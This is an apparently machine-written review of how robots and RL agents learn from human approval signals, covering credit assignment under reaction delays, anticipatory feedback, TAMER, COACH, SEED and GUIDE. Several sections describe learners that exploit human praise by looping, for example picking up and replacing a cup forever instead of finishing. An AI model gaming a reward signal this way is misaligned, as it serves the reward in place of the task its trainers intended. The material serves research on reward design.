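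If some praise is encouragement, the action-signalling learner's assumption is again too strong. "Good" may mean "keep trying" after a clumsy attempt, but the learner would count it as evidence that the clumsy action was correct. The collaboration account extends the communication account to include messages about attention and motivation as well as correctness. However, Thomaz and Breazeal proposed it after seeing what 18 players had done, so data from those players can't be used to test it.

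### Simpler explanations

Players may have guided Sophie to save time. Telling a robot to use the bowl is quicker than waiting for it to try everything else on the shelf. That would explain why they used object rewards most often early in training, but the communication account predicts the same pattern, because a beginner has the most to learn.

In the first garden experiment, everyone judged 24 single steps, so no pattern of praise could shorten the work. When people trained the learning programs, each day ended as soon as the learner reached the house. A loop kept the trainer busy for ten steps instead of four, so anyone in a hurry had a reason to break it. Saving time may explain some anticipatory rewards, but it can't explain why people use praise as a message at all.

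A misunderstanding of the learner is harder to separate from communication, because people who send messages to a reward-maximising program are already wrong about how it learns. The open question is whether they would change their approach if they knew. Sophie's players stopped giving object rewards that had no effect, while the dog's teachers continued with a strategy that failed. This may be because the teachers could see that praise on the path kept the dog out of the garden. They could tell how well the dog was doing. When it followed a script, their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. But nothing on the screen showed them how it learned. An experimenter could separate a correctable mistake from a deeper habit by explaining to some teachers that the dog only collects praise, but Ho and his colleagues did not try this.

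The most serious rival explanation is that people used rewards to guide because they had no other way to communicate. Neither the dog's teachers nor Sophie's players could speak or demonstrate. A person who has only biscuits must use them to explain a route, but if the same person could say "follow the path to the house", they might use the biscuits only as incentives. Ho and his colleagues acknowledge that everyday teaching mixes praise with instructions and demonstrations, and that it is still unclear how people choose between them.

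People who taught the robotic dinosaur in free speech also guided it, so the lack of a separate channel for guidance doesn't explain why people want to guide, though it may explain why they use a reward button to do it. A robot with separate controls for judging and guiding could help distinguish the two explanations. If a missing channel is the whole reason for anticipatory rewards, they should almost disappear once people have another way to guide. If people see praise itself as a way of saying "you're on the right track, go on", some will still use it to encourage the next action.

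## Which action a signal refers to

A person who wants to praise a robot's action has to see it, judge it and press a button. If the robot starts a new action every few seconds, the press clearly refers to the latest one. If it chooses a new movement several times a second, it has started other movements before the person presses the button, and it is unclear which one the praise refers to. The students who judged the simulated car probably had this difficulty.

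Credit assignment means deciding which action or actions a signal refers to. It is harder in ordinary reinforcement learning than in learning from a person, because a reward at the end of a game may be due to any move in it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive person does most of the credit assignment by considering where an action will lead and responding straight away. The program then only has to search the last moments before the signal. Their method, TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), learns to predict the person's approval and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

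Knox and Stone tried it on two problems with very different speeds. In the computer game Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily judge each placement. In the underpowered car problem, the program chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge actions one by one. A designer can slow down a simulation, though this may change the task, but may not be able to slow down a helicopter in flight.

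### Spreading a signal over recent actions

TAMER deals with fast actions by means of a probability distribution of reaction delays. This is a curve, f, that describes how likely a person is to take 0.3 seconds to respond, or 0.5, or any other time. The program assumes that each signal refers to a single action. Because it doesn't know which one, it gives every recent action a credit equal to the probability that this action was the target. For a signal at time t, the credit of an action is

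credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t − end to x = t − start

where "start" and "end" are the times at which the action began and finished. The credit is the area under the curve for all the delays that would connect the action with the signal. The credits of all the actions add up to 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot reaches for a cup from 9.0 to 9.4 seconds, closes its gripper from 9.4 to 9.8, and lifts the cup from 9.8 to 10.2. The person presses "good" at 10.0. Assume the person's reaction delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the distribution Knox, Stone and Breazeal chose for a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. The person must then have been reacting to something between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. Reaching fills 0.2 of those 0.6 seconds, so it gets 1/3 of the credit. Closing fills the other 0.4 seconds and gets 2/3. Lifting gets 0 because it began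 too late for the person to have reacted to it.

The lower limit of 0.2 seconds reflects how fast people can respond, and Knox and Stone support it with an earlier study of response times in visual search. Designers agree much less about the upper limit. Knox and Stone set it at 0.6 seconds for the car, while *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses 4 seconds for an Atari bowling game. A 4-second limit would spread the credit from the press in the kitchen over ten actions of 0.4 seconds each, and no action would receive more than about 0.11 of it. A wide range usually includes the right action, but it also gives credit to many wrong ones.

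Programs also differ in how they use a credit of 1/3. The program for the physical robot adds a third of the signal to the score for reaching, recording it as mildly good. Deep TAMER records reaching as fully good but gives that record a third of the usual influence on learning. Either way, an action the person may not have noticed gains some approval. Repetition corrects the error if the robot closes its gripper after a variety of movements, because closing then receives more credit than any one of them. If closing always follows the same reach, the program has little chance of separating the effects of the two actions on the person's approval.

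Longer actions reduce the problem. The physical robot, Nexi, was a humanoid on wheels that learned to turn, drive forward or stay still depending on where the trainer held an object. Whenever Nexi changed its action, its base needed time to pick up speed, so the action began in the program before the trainer could see it, and some signals went to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues therefore made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds. If presses come at random moments, the 0.6 seconds to which a press may refer fall entirely within one action 60% of the time for 1.5-second actions and 76% of the time for 2.5-second actions. This never happens with 0.4-second actions. The drawback of longer actions is that the robot reconsiders what it is doing less often.

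The most common cause of failed training sessions with Nexi was lost tracking, not delay. The cameras sometimes lost sight of the object, and the program went on using its last known position. When the trainer approved of a turn towards the object, the program then recorded approval of a turn in some other situation. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this. A program has to match a signal with the right state as well as the right action. Knox did all the training himself, so we can't tell from these sessions how often other people would have had the same problem.

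### Fixed delays and fading traces

A simpler method assumes that the person always takes the same time to respond. COACH, an algorithm that treats approval as a comparison with the robot's current behaviour, works this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to the video game Minecraft. They report that a delay of just over one second suited their trainers and tasks, whereas COACH's designers had found 0.2 seconds appropriate. They think a designer has to set the delay for each trainer and domain.

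With a fixed delay of 0.5 seconds, the press at 10.0 seconds refers to whatever the robot was doing at 9.5, so closing the gripper gets all the credit. If this person takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the press was about reaching, which gets no credit. A correct fixed delay is more precise than a distribution, but an incorrect one may assign the whole signal to the wrong action.

COACH combines the delay with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. Each new action enters the record at full strength, and the program multiplies the strength of all earlier ones by a number λ between 0 and 1:

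e ← λe + (entry for the new action)

In COACH, each entry in the record is the change to the policy that would make the action more likely. When a signal arrives, the program applies it to every entry in proportion to that entry's remaining strength. With λ at 0.5 and no delay, a press at 10.0 would count fully for lifting, half for closing and a quarter for reaching. This gives most credit to an action the person hasn't had time to judge, so the trace also needs the delay. If the program shifts the press back by 0.5 seconds, the press counts fully for closing and half for reaching.

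TAMER's distribution and the trace both spread a signal backwards, but for different reasons. TAMER spreads it because it is unclear which single action the person meant. Because people comment on only a few of the robot's actions, Arumugam and colleagues use the trace to let one "good" apply to a whole sequence. The trace's strengths therefore don't have to add up to 1. They also fade with each action rather than with time, so the same press reaches further back in time when the robot's actions are longer. In the Minecraft version, the record for each signal starts after the previous signal, so a new press doesn't change how the robot rates actions that the trainer has already judged.

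The table gives the credit each method assigns for the press at 10.0 seconds. Its last column adds the robot's next action, carrying the cup to the dishwasher.

| Method | Reaching (9.0–9.4 s) | Closing (9.4–9.8 s) | Lifting (9.8–10.2 s) | Carrying (10.2–10.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 s | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed delay of 0.5 s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace with λ = 0.5, no delay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
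| Trace with λ = 0.5 after a delay of 0.5 s | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Signals that come too early

Carrying gets no credit from any of these methods, because it hasn't begun when the person presses the button. Warnell and colleagues make this a requirement by giving zero weight to any action that starts after the signal. This rule is correct when the person is reacting to what the robot did. However, Sophie's players also sent anticipatory rewards, and for these the rule excludes the action the person meant.

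All the methods credit an earlier action instead, as in the example where praise for the bowl taught Sophie to put down the spoon. A better estimate of the person's reaction time wouldn't help, because the person wasn't reacting to the earlier action.

Disapproval can also come before the action it refers to. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) give the examples of a child walking towards a dangerous street and a dog edging towards a steak. Most people would call out sharply, although neither the child nor the dog has done anything wrong yet. *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, a study with a robot and a computer game, likewise treats negative feedback as a comment on both past and intended actions. When the unwanted action continues the current one, a warning does less damage than misplaced encouragement,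 because a program that applies the warning to the dog's last step towards the steak still penalises roughly the right action.

A designer could extend the distribution of delays below zero, so that part of every signal goes to the next action. But nobody knows how large that part should be, since the log from Sophie's Kitchen couldn't show how many ordinary signals were about the next action. The previous action would also get less of each signal, even when the person was simply reacting to it. And the robot might do something the person didn't expect. If a player praises the bowl and Sophie then picks up the flour, the program would reward picking up the flour. To use an anticipatory reward, the program has to identify which action the person had in mind. The robot can make this much easier by showing what it plans to do.

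### Showing the next action

In the version of TAMER that Knox and colleagues built for Nexi, the robot says the name of its next action, such as "left" or "right", while it carries out the current one. The trainer has two buttons for approving or disapproving of the current action and two more for the announced one. The program keeps a separate record of the announcements and distributes credit over them with the same delay calculation it uses for ordinary feedback. It stores the signal with the planned action and the state in which it predicts the robot will take that action. The program learns from these examples together with those from ordinary feedback.

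If Nexi announces "forward" while it is turning towards a wall, the trainer can press "bad" to disapprove of the plan. The program then predicts less approval for driving forward in that position, even though the robot has never tried it there. Knox and colleagues point out that a robot can learn this way to avoid a catastrophe without experiencing one. Even harmless mistakes wasted time on the real robot, because Nexi was slow to get back to where it had been.

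This works because the robot has already spoken by the time the trainer presses the button, so the signal is again an ordinary late reaction, in this case to the announcement. By choosing a button, the trainer also settles the hardest question, whether the signal is about the past or the future. Choosing is extra work under time pressure, and Knox and colleagues hoped to replace the second pair of buttons with an analysis of the trainer's tone of voice. They presented the system as a prototype and had not yet compared training with and without it. Spoken announcements also require slow actions, because nobody could follow a new announcement every 150 milliseconds.

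A robot can also show its options without speaking. Thomaz tested this in a version of Sophie's Kitchen that people played online. Players could click on an object to suggest that Sophie use it next. For one group, Sophie looked for one second at each object it was considering before it acted. It glanced only once when one action was clearly the best, but looked from object to object when several had about the same value, so the player could see that it was undecided.

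Thomaz found that people who saw Sophie's gaze gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more equally good choices, compared with 36% for people who did not see it (t(51) = 1.96, p = 0.027). When Sophie had three choices or fewer, the shares were 79% with gaze and 85% without (t(51) = −2.22, p = 0.015). Each group's percentages add up to more than 100 because both comparisons include moments with exactly three choices. Counting those moments separately, people gave 21% of their guidance with gaze and 15% without when Sophie had four or five choices, and 52% and 64% when Sophie had one or two.

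Gaze therefore moved some of the players' help to the moments when Sophie needed it, but the effect was modest. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the direction Thomaz had predicted. A two-tailed test would put the p-value of the first result just above the usual limit of 0.05. Sophie's looking also took time, especially when she had many choices. Players in the gaze group had more time to click at those moments, and some of the improvement may come from the longer pause. Thomaz notes that the other group also had ample time, but that time was the same for every action. A control group with equally long pauses and no gaze would have separated the effect of the gaze from that of the pause.

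The experiment also measured when people gave guidance, not which actions their rewards referred to. It suggests that people respond to a display of what a robot is considering, which a designer must rely on to interpret anticipatory rewards. Such a display can also mislead people. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, analysed 20 studies of robot teaching, a selection they do not claim is comprehensive. In some of these studies the robot was not learning, yet its gaze and responsiveness were enough to make people exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing. A robot that looks at the bowl encourages its teacher to give advice about the bowl, and that effort is wasted if the program can't use the advice.

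### Approval before execution

Nexi announces its next action and then carries on without waiting for an answer. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious system, SEED, in which a robot arm submits each action for approval before moving.

SEED's robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as picking up, placing and pushing, and decides where to apply them. The program draws each proposal on a camera image of the workspace, using a red dot and line for the position and a green bar for the gripper's angle. In one example, the robot proposes to pick up a broom, but the dot is too far from the handle, so the trainer answers "bad". The program stores the answer as +1 or −1 and learns to predict such answers. In Hiranaka and colleagues' published algorithm, the robot executes a proposal only if the answer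 is +1. After a "bad", the arm stays still and the program makes another proposal. They also describe an initial phase in which the trainer judges proposals from the images alone and lets the robot move only once its choices have become reliable.

Asking for feedback on each proposed action removes the problem of delay, because each answer belongs to one proposal, whether the person takes half a second or a minute. It also makes anticipatory reward the normal form of feedback.

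Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED with a real robot arm, which had to sweep a toy into a dustpan, put a toy in a drawer, and cook a hot dog. They counted safety violations, such as damage or a failure that someone had to fix by hand, as a share of all decisions. SEED's rates on the three tasks were 1.11%, 0.40% and 0.51%. The rates were 8.50%, 1.19% and 3.54% for a comparison program that used the same kind of skills but learned from automatic rewards, without a person.

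Hiranaka and colleagues credit the difference mainly to the check before execution. But SEED also learned from a person's judgements, which would have improved its choices even if the robot had acted first and been judged afterwards. The experiment didn't include a version that had the same skills but was judged only after acting, so it can't show how much safety the check itself added. It also involved very few people. Each task had one trainer, who trained the robot twice. The second attempt went much better, which Hiranaka and colleagues attribute to the trainers learning to give better feedback.

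Approval in advance can also miss failures that happen during the action. The trainer judges a picture of a plan, and the program stores the answer before the arm moves. If the trainer approves a grasp and the cup then slips, the stored answer is still +1, whereas feedback given after the action would have reflected the failure. The method also needs actions that a person can understand from a drawing and that are long enough to justify pausing for approval. One of SEED's skills typically takes about 100 low-level movements, too many to approve one by one.

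### Waiting for a signal or asking for one

SEED requests every judgement, while in TAMER the person volunteers them. A request identifies the action being judged. A volunteered signal is harder to match to an action, but its timing is informative because something has just prompted the person to give it.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared two ways of timing feedback in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates across the paths of two other robots. They also indicated, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the humanoid robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could open the question whenever they liked. For the other group, the system opened it after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt.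 The researchers excluded four of the 48 participants because they gave no feedback, which left 23 in the first group and 21 in the second.

People gave more answers when the system asked for them, an average of 9.22 each compared with 5.24 when they chose their own moments, and the analysis found no credible difference in mental workload. But 93% of the requested answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. The volunteered answers also agreed better with how safe people said in a later questionnaire that they had felt. An increase of one unit on the normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 in the group that chose its own moments, but by only about 1.07 in the group that was asked. The difference between the groups was 1.0 in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

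Coroiu and colleagues conclude that volunteered feedback carries more information than feedback the system asks for, and is more sensitive to safety violations. The evidence for the second claim is weak. They calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each answer. The difference between the groups on this measure was small, at 0.16, and its interval included zero. It was also in the opposite direction to the claim, since thumbs-up became slightly less likely after a close approach when the system had asked, and hardly changed when people had volunteered. The volunteered answers matched people's general feeling of safety, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they marked the particular moments when the robot came too close.

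The design also favoured the volunteers. The system asked for feedback just as the robot had finished a delivery, when people may have been pleased with it for other reasons. Asking when two robots crossed paths might have drawn more criticism. The robot also wasn't learning, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback would have trained it better.

These results don't count directly against SEED, because its requests for feedback are much more specific. Coroiu's participants had to sum up the robot's behavior over three deliveries, while SEED's trainers judged one visible proposal for the robot's next action. But someone who worries about a robot passing too close behind them needs a way to say so at that moment, even if the robot hasn't asked for feedback.

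## Approval as a number: reward to collect or judgement to predict

Once a program has matched a signal to an action, it can use the number in two ways. It can treat the number as a reward and try to collect as much as possible over time, as Cobot and Sophie did. It can also treat the number as a judgement and learn to predict what the person will think of each action. The same presses of "good" and "bad" can teach one kind of program to finish a task and the other to avoid finishing it.

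### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose a person trains the kitchen robot by giving +1 for every step towards a loaded dishwasher and −0.5 for every step back. Picking up the cup earns +1, putting it back on the table earns −0.5, and loading it earns +1. The task ends once the cup is in the dishwasher, so the robot gets no more approval.

Loading comes one step after picking up, so the total for finishing the task is

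1 + γ

The robot could also pick up the cup, put it back and start again, for ever. Each round takes two steps and earns 1 − 0.5γ, and each round counts γ² times as much as the one before. The total for looping is

(1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.75, finishing is worth 1.75 and looping 1.43, so a robot that maximises reward loads the dishwasher. At γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 1.9 and looping 2.89, so the robot never loads the dishwasher. The two totals are equal at a γ of about 0.82. At γ = 1 the total for looping is infinite, so no finite amount of praise for loading could exceed it.

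Starting the robot further from the dishwasher wouldn't help, because it could go as far as the last step and loop there. A larger reward for finishing does help if γ is below 1, but the person would have to know how large to make it. Loading would have to earn more than 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and more than 24.6 at γ = 0.99. Few people would guess that the higher γ requires them to press "good" 25 times when the cup goes in.

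Sophie's program used a γ of 0.75, which is low enough in this example but would be too high with a gentler trainer. If putting the cup back earned only −0.1, looping would win at any γ above 0.66.

### Training far-sighted learners with praise

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that designers had been choosing low discount factors for programs that learn from people. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, whereas the factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was worth 0.134 times as much as an immediate one. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone suspected that praise was the cause.

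Of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive the underpowered car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

Knox and Stone then used records of the approval that 19 people had given the car to build a model of each person's approval. Each model served as the reward function for a reinforcement learner at various values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top of the hill within the limit of 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The far-sighted learners collected more predicted approval than the short-sighted ones but did the task worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners at γ = 1, and each was going round in circles.

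These people had trained a program that considered only immediate approval, and they might have sent different signals to one that also considered future approval. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot with γ set beforehand to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to cross a 30-square maze, which took at least 19 steps, and training ended once it had reached the end five times or taken 300 steps.

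Robots did worse as γ rose. Those with γ = 0 completed all five rounds significantly more often than those with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but with ten people in one group and eight in the other, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Knox and Stone later searched the approval models for positive reward cycles, which they call positive circuits, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models.

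The ratio of praise to punishment makes loops a convincing explanation. At each value of γ, every robot that never reached the goal received a higher ratio than every robot that reached it. If the signals had only reflected how well the robots were doing, the failing robots would have received the lower ratios.

Some trainers seem to have adapted. Everyone who trained a robot with γ = 0 gave more praise than punishment, while most people who trained one with γ at 0.99 or above gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot responded only to the punishment key. The dog's teachers in the garden experiments, however, didn't cut their praise for correct steps when the dog exploited it. The two results are compatible because Knox and Stone counted all signals together, and a robot that walks in circles takes many wrong steps that its trainer can punish.

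### Removing the loop

A trainer could avoid loops by sending only negative signals, since a robot penalized at every step will try to finish quickly. But this works only if every way of ending the task is a success. Otherwise, the robot might learn to end it by dropping the cup and breaking it.

Programmers who write reward functions can use a more precise remedy, potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell set out in 1999 in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The programmer assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s', the program adds an extra reward of

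γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward that belongs to the task itself. For the kitchen robot, the potential could be minus the number of steps left: −2 with the cup on the table, −1 with the cup in the gripper and 0 with the cup in the dishwasher. At γ = 0.9, the extra reward is then 1.1 for picking up the cup, 1 for loading it and −0.8 for putting it back.

Finishing the task earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 in extra reward. A robot that loops for ever earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 in the first round, and 0.38/(1 − 0.81) = 2 in all. The totals are equal because every potential the robot gains by entering a state is subtracted when it leaves. The extra rewards therefore can't change which behaviour is best, and the task's own reward of +1 for loading makes finishing better than looping. The extra rewards still speed up learning, because they show the robot that it is making progress before it finishes the task.

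Human signals don't have to follow this formula, and trainers could hardly make them follow it, because the right punishment for a step back depends on the praise for the step forward and on γ, which the trainer doesn't know. At γ = 0.9, the person who gave +1 for each step forward would have had to give about −0.71 for putting the cup back, but gave only −0.5.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried a different remedy. They left the person's signals as they were and changed the program so that it no longer treated the goal as the end, which meant the robot could keep receiving praise after finishing. Suppose a new dirty cup appears on the table as soon as the robot has loaded the previous one. A robot that keeps loading cups now earns +1 at every step, which at γ = 0.9 adds up to 10, far more than the 2.89 from looping.

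Knox and Stone made this change and repeated the maze experiment with 107 people. Robots now did about equally well at every γ below 1. The researchers describe the group with γ = 0.99 as the first in which people consistently succeeded in training a far-sighted learner with live rewards.

These far-sighted robots had also learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 that learned the route at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the route. When Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. Knox and Stone note that robots with different discount factors may have visited the squares off the route more or less often during training, so some of the advantage there may have come from experience.

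The remedy worked less well in conditions closer to those of a larger task. In the maze, the program could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. A program with millions of states has to concentrate on those near the robot's current position, as Q-learning does. When Knox and Stone restricted the program in a similar way, the median robot took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 without the restriction. They think praise was again responsible. Squares the robot had visited gained positive values while distant ones stayed at zero, so the robot tended to stay where people had already praised it.

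Another version of the maze had a pit that ended the round and was closer to the start than the goal was. When the program treated the pit and the goal as endings, the restricted learner succeeded more often than the unrestricted one (p = 0.04), apparently because it was worse at finding the loops. Using a better optimiser therefore does not correct a badly chosen objective. Knox and Stone recommend that practical systems learn from immediate approval for now, while researchers keep working on far-sighted learning.

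### Predicting approval

TAMER learns from immediate approval alone. Its program keeps a prediction, H(s,a), of how much the person would approve of action a in state s. In the simplest case, with a separate entry for every state and action, a signal h changes the prediction by

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α(h − H(s,a))

This is the Q-learning rule without the term for the next state. With α at 0.3, one "good" for picking up the cup raises the prediction from 0 to 0.3, and a second raises it to 0.51. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction.

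With the cup in its gripper, the robot compares a predicted +1 for loading the cup with a predicted −0.5 for putting it back, so it loads the cup. The comparison leaves out any praise the robot could earn later by picking the cup up again. The robot would still load the cup if a more lenient person gave +0.2 for putting it back. It chooses wrongly only when the person approves more of a wrong action than of the right one in the same state.

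Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought ahead. If so, adding up future approval is also unnecessary. Someone praises the robot for picking up a cup because it can then load the cup into the dishwasher. A program that adds the approval it expects for loading the cup counts the same outcome twice.

TAMER also avoids Q-learning's problem with silence. It makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because they may have stopped watching or may be satisfied.

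The robot also doesn't usually need random actions to explore. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and when the person disapproves, that prediction falls until another action's is higher and the robot tries that one instead. In larger tasks, the program uses a model that estimates approval from features of the situation instead of keeping a separate entry for each state. Praise for grasping one cup then also raises the prediction for grasping a cup a few centimetres away. Any standard method for predicting numbers from examples will work if it can keep learning as signals arrive.

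In the first tests of this kind of training, people taught a program to play Tetris. Knox and Stone (2008) report in *TAMER* that the program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

The drawback is that the robot depends on its trainer's foresight. Suppose a person approves when the robot puts a large pot in the lower rack, not realising that the pot blocks the spray arm. A robot rewarded for clean dishes could eventually discover the problem, but a TAMER robot would keep putting the pot there because it correctly predicts that the person will approve. Knox and Stone accept that a program needs some other way of exploring when the trainer doesn't know what an action is worth.

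The trainer also has to teach every part of the behaviour, because the model contains which actions to take but not their goal. When the route through the maze was blocked, no robot that learned only from immediate approval found a way around. Their trainers would have had to teach them the detour.

### Combining approval with a task reward

In the early tests, TAMER robots started far ahead, but many programs that learned from the task's own reward later overtook them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the different strengths of the two signals. Human approval gives information at every step but contains mistakes, while the task reward is correct by definition but often arrives only at the end. They tested eight ways for a reinforcement learner to use an approval model that a person had already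 trained.

| Where the prediction H enters | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Reward | Adds H to the task reward, with a weight that fades |
| Reward | Uses the highest H in each state as the state's potential |
| Description of the state | Gives the learner H as one more feature |
| Starting values | Trains the action values to match H before learning begins |
| Action values | Adds a fixed multiple of H wherever it uses an action value |
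| Set of actions | Adds the action that TAMER would choose as an extra option |
| Choice of action | Adds H to the action values only when choosing, with a weight that fades |
| Choice of action | Lets TAMER choose, with a probability that starts at 1 and fades |

Fading limits the damage from a trainer's mistakes. Knox and Stone reduced the fading weights by 2% after every round, so H had half its initial influence after 34 rounds and about 13% after 100. The learner could then correct the trainer's mistakes by learning from the real reward.

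They tested the methods on the underpowered car with approval models from two trainers. Several methods earned more total reward over the whole of learning and performed better at the end than TAMER or reinforcement learning alone, while others didn't help. The results show that the two signals can complement each other, but one task and two trainers are too few to establish which combination a robot should use.

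The car task is also an easy test for any method that adds approval to the reward. The car loses 1 point at every step and predicted approval is never higher than +1, so with any weight below 1, every loop loses points overall. In a task like the kitchen robot's, where steps carry no penalty, the same method could create the loop that TAMER avoids. The two methods that use H only to choose actions don't have this problem, because the program never adds up approval over time. They also learn action values from the task reward alone, so a trainer's mistake disappears once the weight has faded.

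In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) still considered the best way to combine the two signals an open question nine years later. They describe DQN-TAMER, which trains a TAMER learner and a reinforcement learner side by side and takes a weighted average of their policies. They also describe a method in which a person blocks only catastrophic actions and a program learns to recognise and block them itself. They regard this as TAMER with a task reward and no positive feedback. Because the person gives no praise, the common bias towards praise can't affect the result.

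### Deep TAMER and GUIDE

Early versions of TAMER relied on features a designer chose, such as the car's position and speed. In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues replaced the simple model with a deep neural network so that people could train programs in much more complex settings, including an Atari bowling game. The trained program outperformed its trainers at the game.

Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that trainers don't have to be experts at a task and that their own skill doesn't limit the learner. Trainers may still need foresight, however. In bowling, the result of a throw is visible within seconds, so the trainers could recognise good throws that they couldn't reliably produce. They would have had more trouble judging an action whose consequences appeared an hour later.

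*GUIDE* (2024) describes a system that treats approval both as a reward to collect and as a judgement to predict. The person watches the program act and continuously rates its behaviour on a scale from −1 to +1. At each decision, the program converts the current rating into a reward and adds it to the task's own reward, which is sparse. Meanwhile, a second neural network learns to predict the person's ratings from what the program sees and does. When the person leaves, this network supplies the ratings for the rest of the training.

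This arrangement requires less human attention, since a person has to watch only the first part of a long training run. It also gives the learner a task reward, which can compensate for a trainer's lack of foresight. But the program collects approval as reward, so the calculation for the cup applies to it too. If γ is high and the ratings are generous, the reward for finishing has to outweigh the praise available along the way.

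Replacing the trainer with a network that predicts their ratings makes this risk harder to manage. A trainer who sees a robot going round in circles can start punishing it, as some of the maze trainers did. The network can only repeat the ratings it has learned, so it will keep rewarding the same steps each time round. A designer using one therefore needs to check progress on the task separately, because a rising total of predicted approval could mean that the robot is improving or that it has found a loop.

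### Two buttons or a scale

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor to GUIDE, presents that system's continuous ratings as an improvement on TAMER, which it describes as using only −1, 0 and +1. A continuous scale can express how good an action is, not just whether it is good, but whether this helps the robot depends on how consistently people use the scale.

A numerical scale can help a robot choose between two good actions even when each rating is unreliable. Suppose two ways of gripping a cup deserve ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, and a person's ratings vary at random around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3. One rating of each grip would put them in the right order 68% of the time, and an average of ten ratings each would do so 93% of the time. If the person had only two buttons and pressed "good" for anything above zero, both grips would get a "good" almost every time, and the robot would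 have little basis for choosing between them. Two buttons would be enough if one grip deserved 0.8 and the other −0.8.

Collecting more ratings averages out random variation but not a change in the person's standards. Knox and Stone recommend giving recent signals more weight because they expect trainers to demand more as a robot improves, though they had not tested that expectation. Suppose the person rates the worse grip at the start of training and the better one later, after their standards have risen by 0.3. The worse grip keeps its average of 0.6 and the better one gets 0.5, so the robot chooses the worse grip however many ratings it collects. The shift would hardly have affected ratings given with the two buttons, since the person would still have rated both grips good.

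Researchers have seldom compared binary and graded ratings directly. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback, and name one that compares the noise in the two. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that people usually give numerical rewards that are not optimal for the learner. This is a reason for caution about graded ratings, but it doesn't show that binary ratings are better.

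The best evidence for grades comes from a slightly different task. In the user study from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two possible robot movements by either choosing the better one or using a slider to show how strongly they preferred it. The robot learned significantly better from the slider. People found the plain choice slightly easier, and to the researchers' surprise, they didn't think the slider let them express more. They could see both movements, so a gradual change in their standards could do little harm. Someone who rates one action at a time has no second action to compare it with, so the result may not carry over to approval signals.

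An interface can supply the reference point. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored a simulated robot's whole attempts to press a button. Next to each new attempt, the screen showed four earlier ones with their scores: two that the program predicted would deserve a similar score, and two in which the robot had moved along a similar path. People could revise the old scores and skip an attempt they found hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. However, only a few people took part and all of them saw the examples, so the experiment can't show how much the examples helped.

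*Pref-GUIDE* applies preference-based learning to real-time ratings, so the program learns from comparisons between stretches of behaviour rather than from the ratings' absolute values. If someone rates one grasp 0.7 and another 0.4 a few seconds later, the program can infer that the first was better, even if the same person would have rated both much higher ten minutes earlier. Comparing ratings given close together makes learning less sensitive to changing standards, but it discards some information about how much better the first grasp was.

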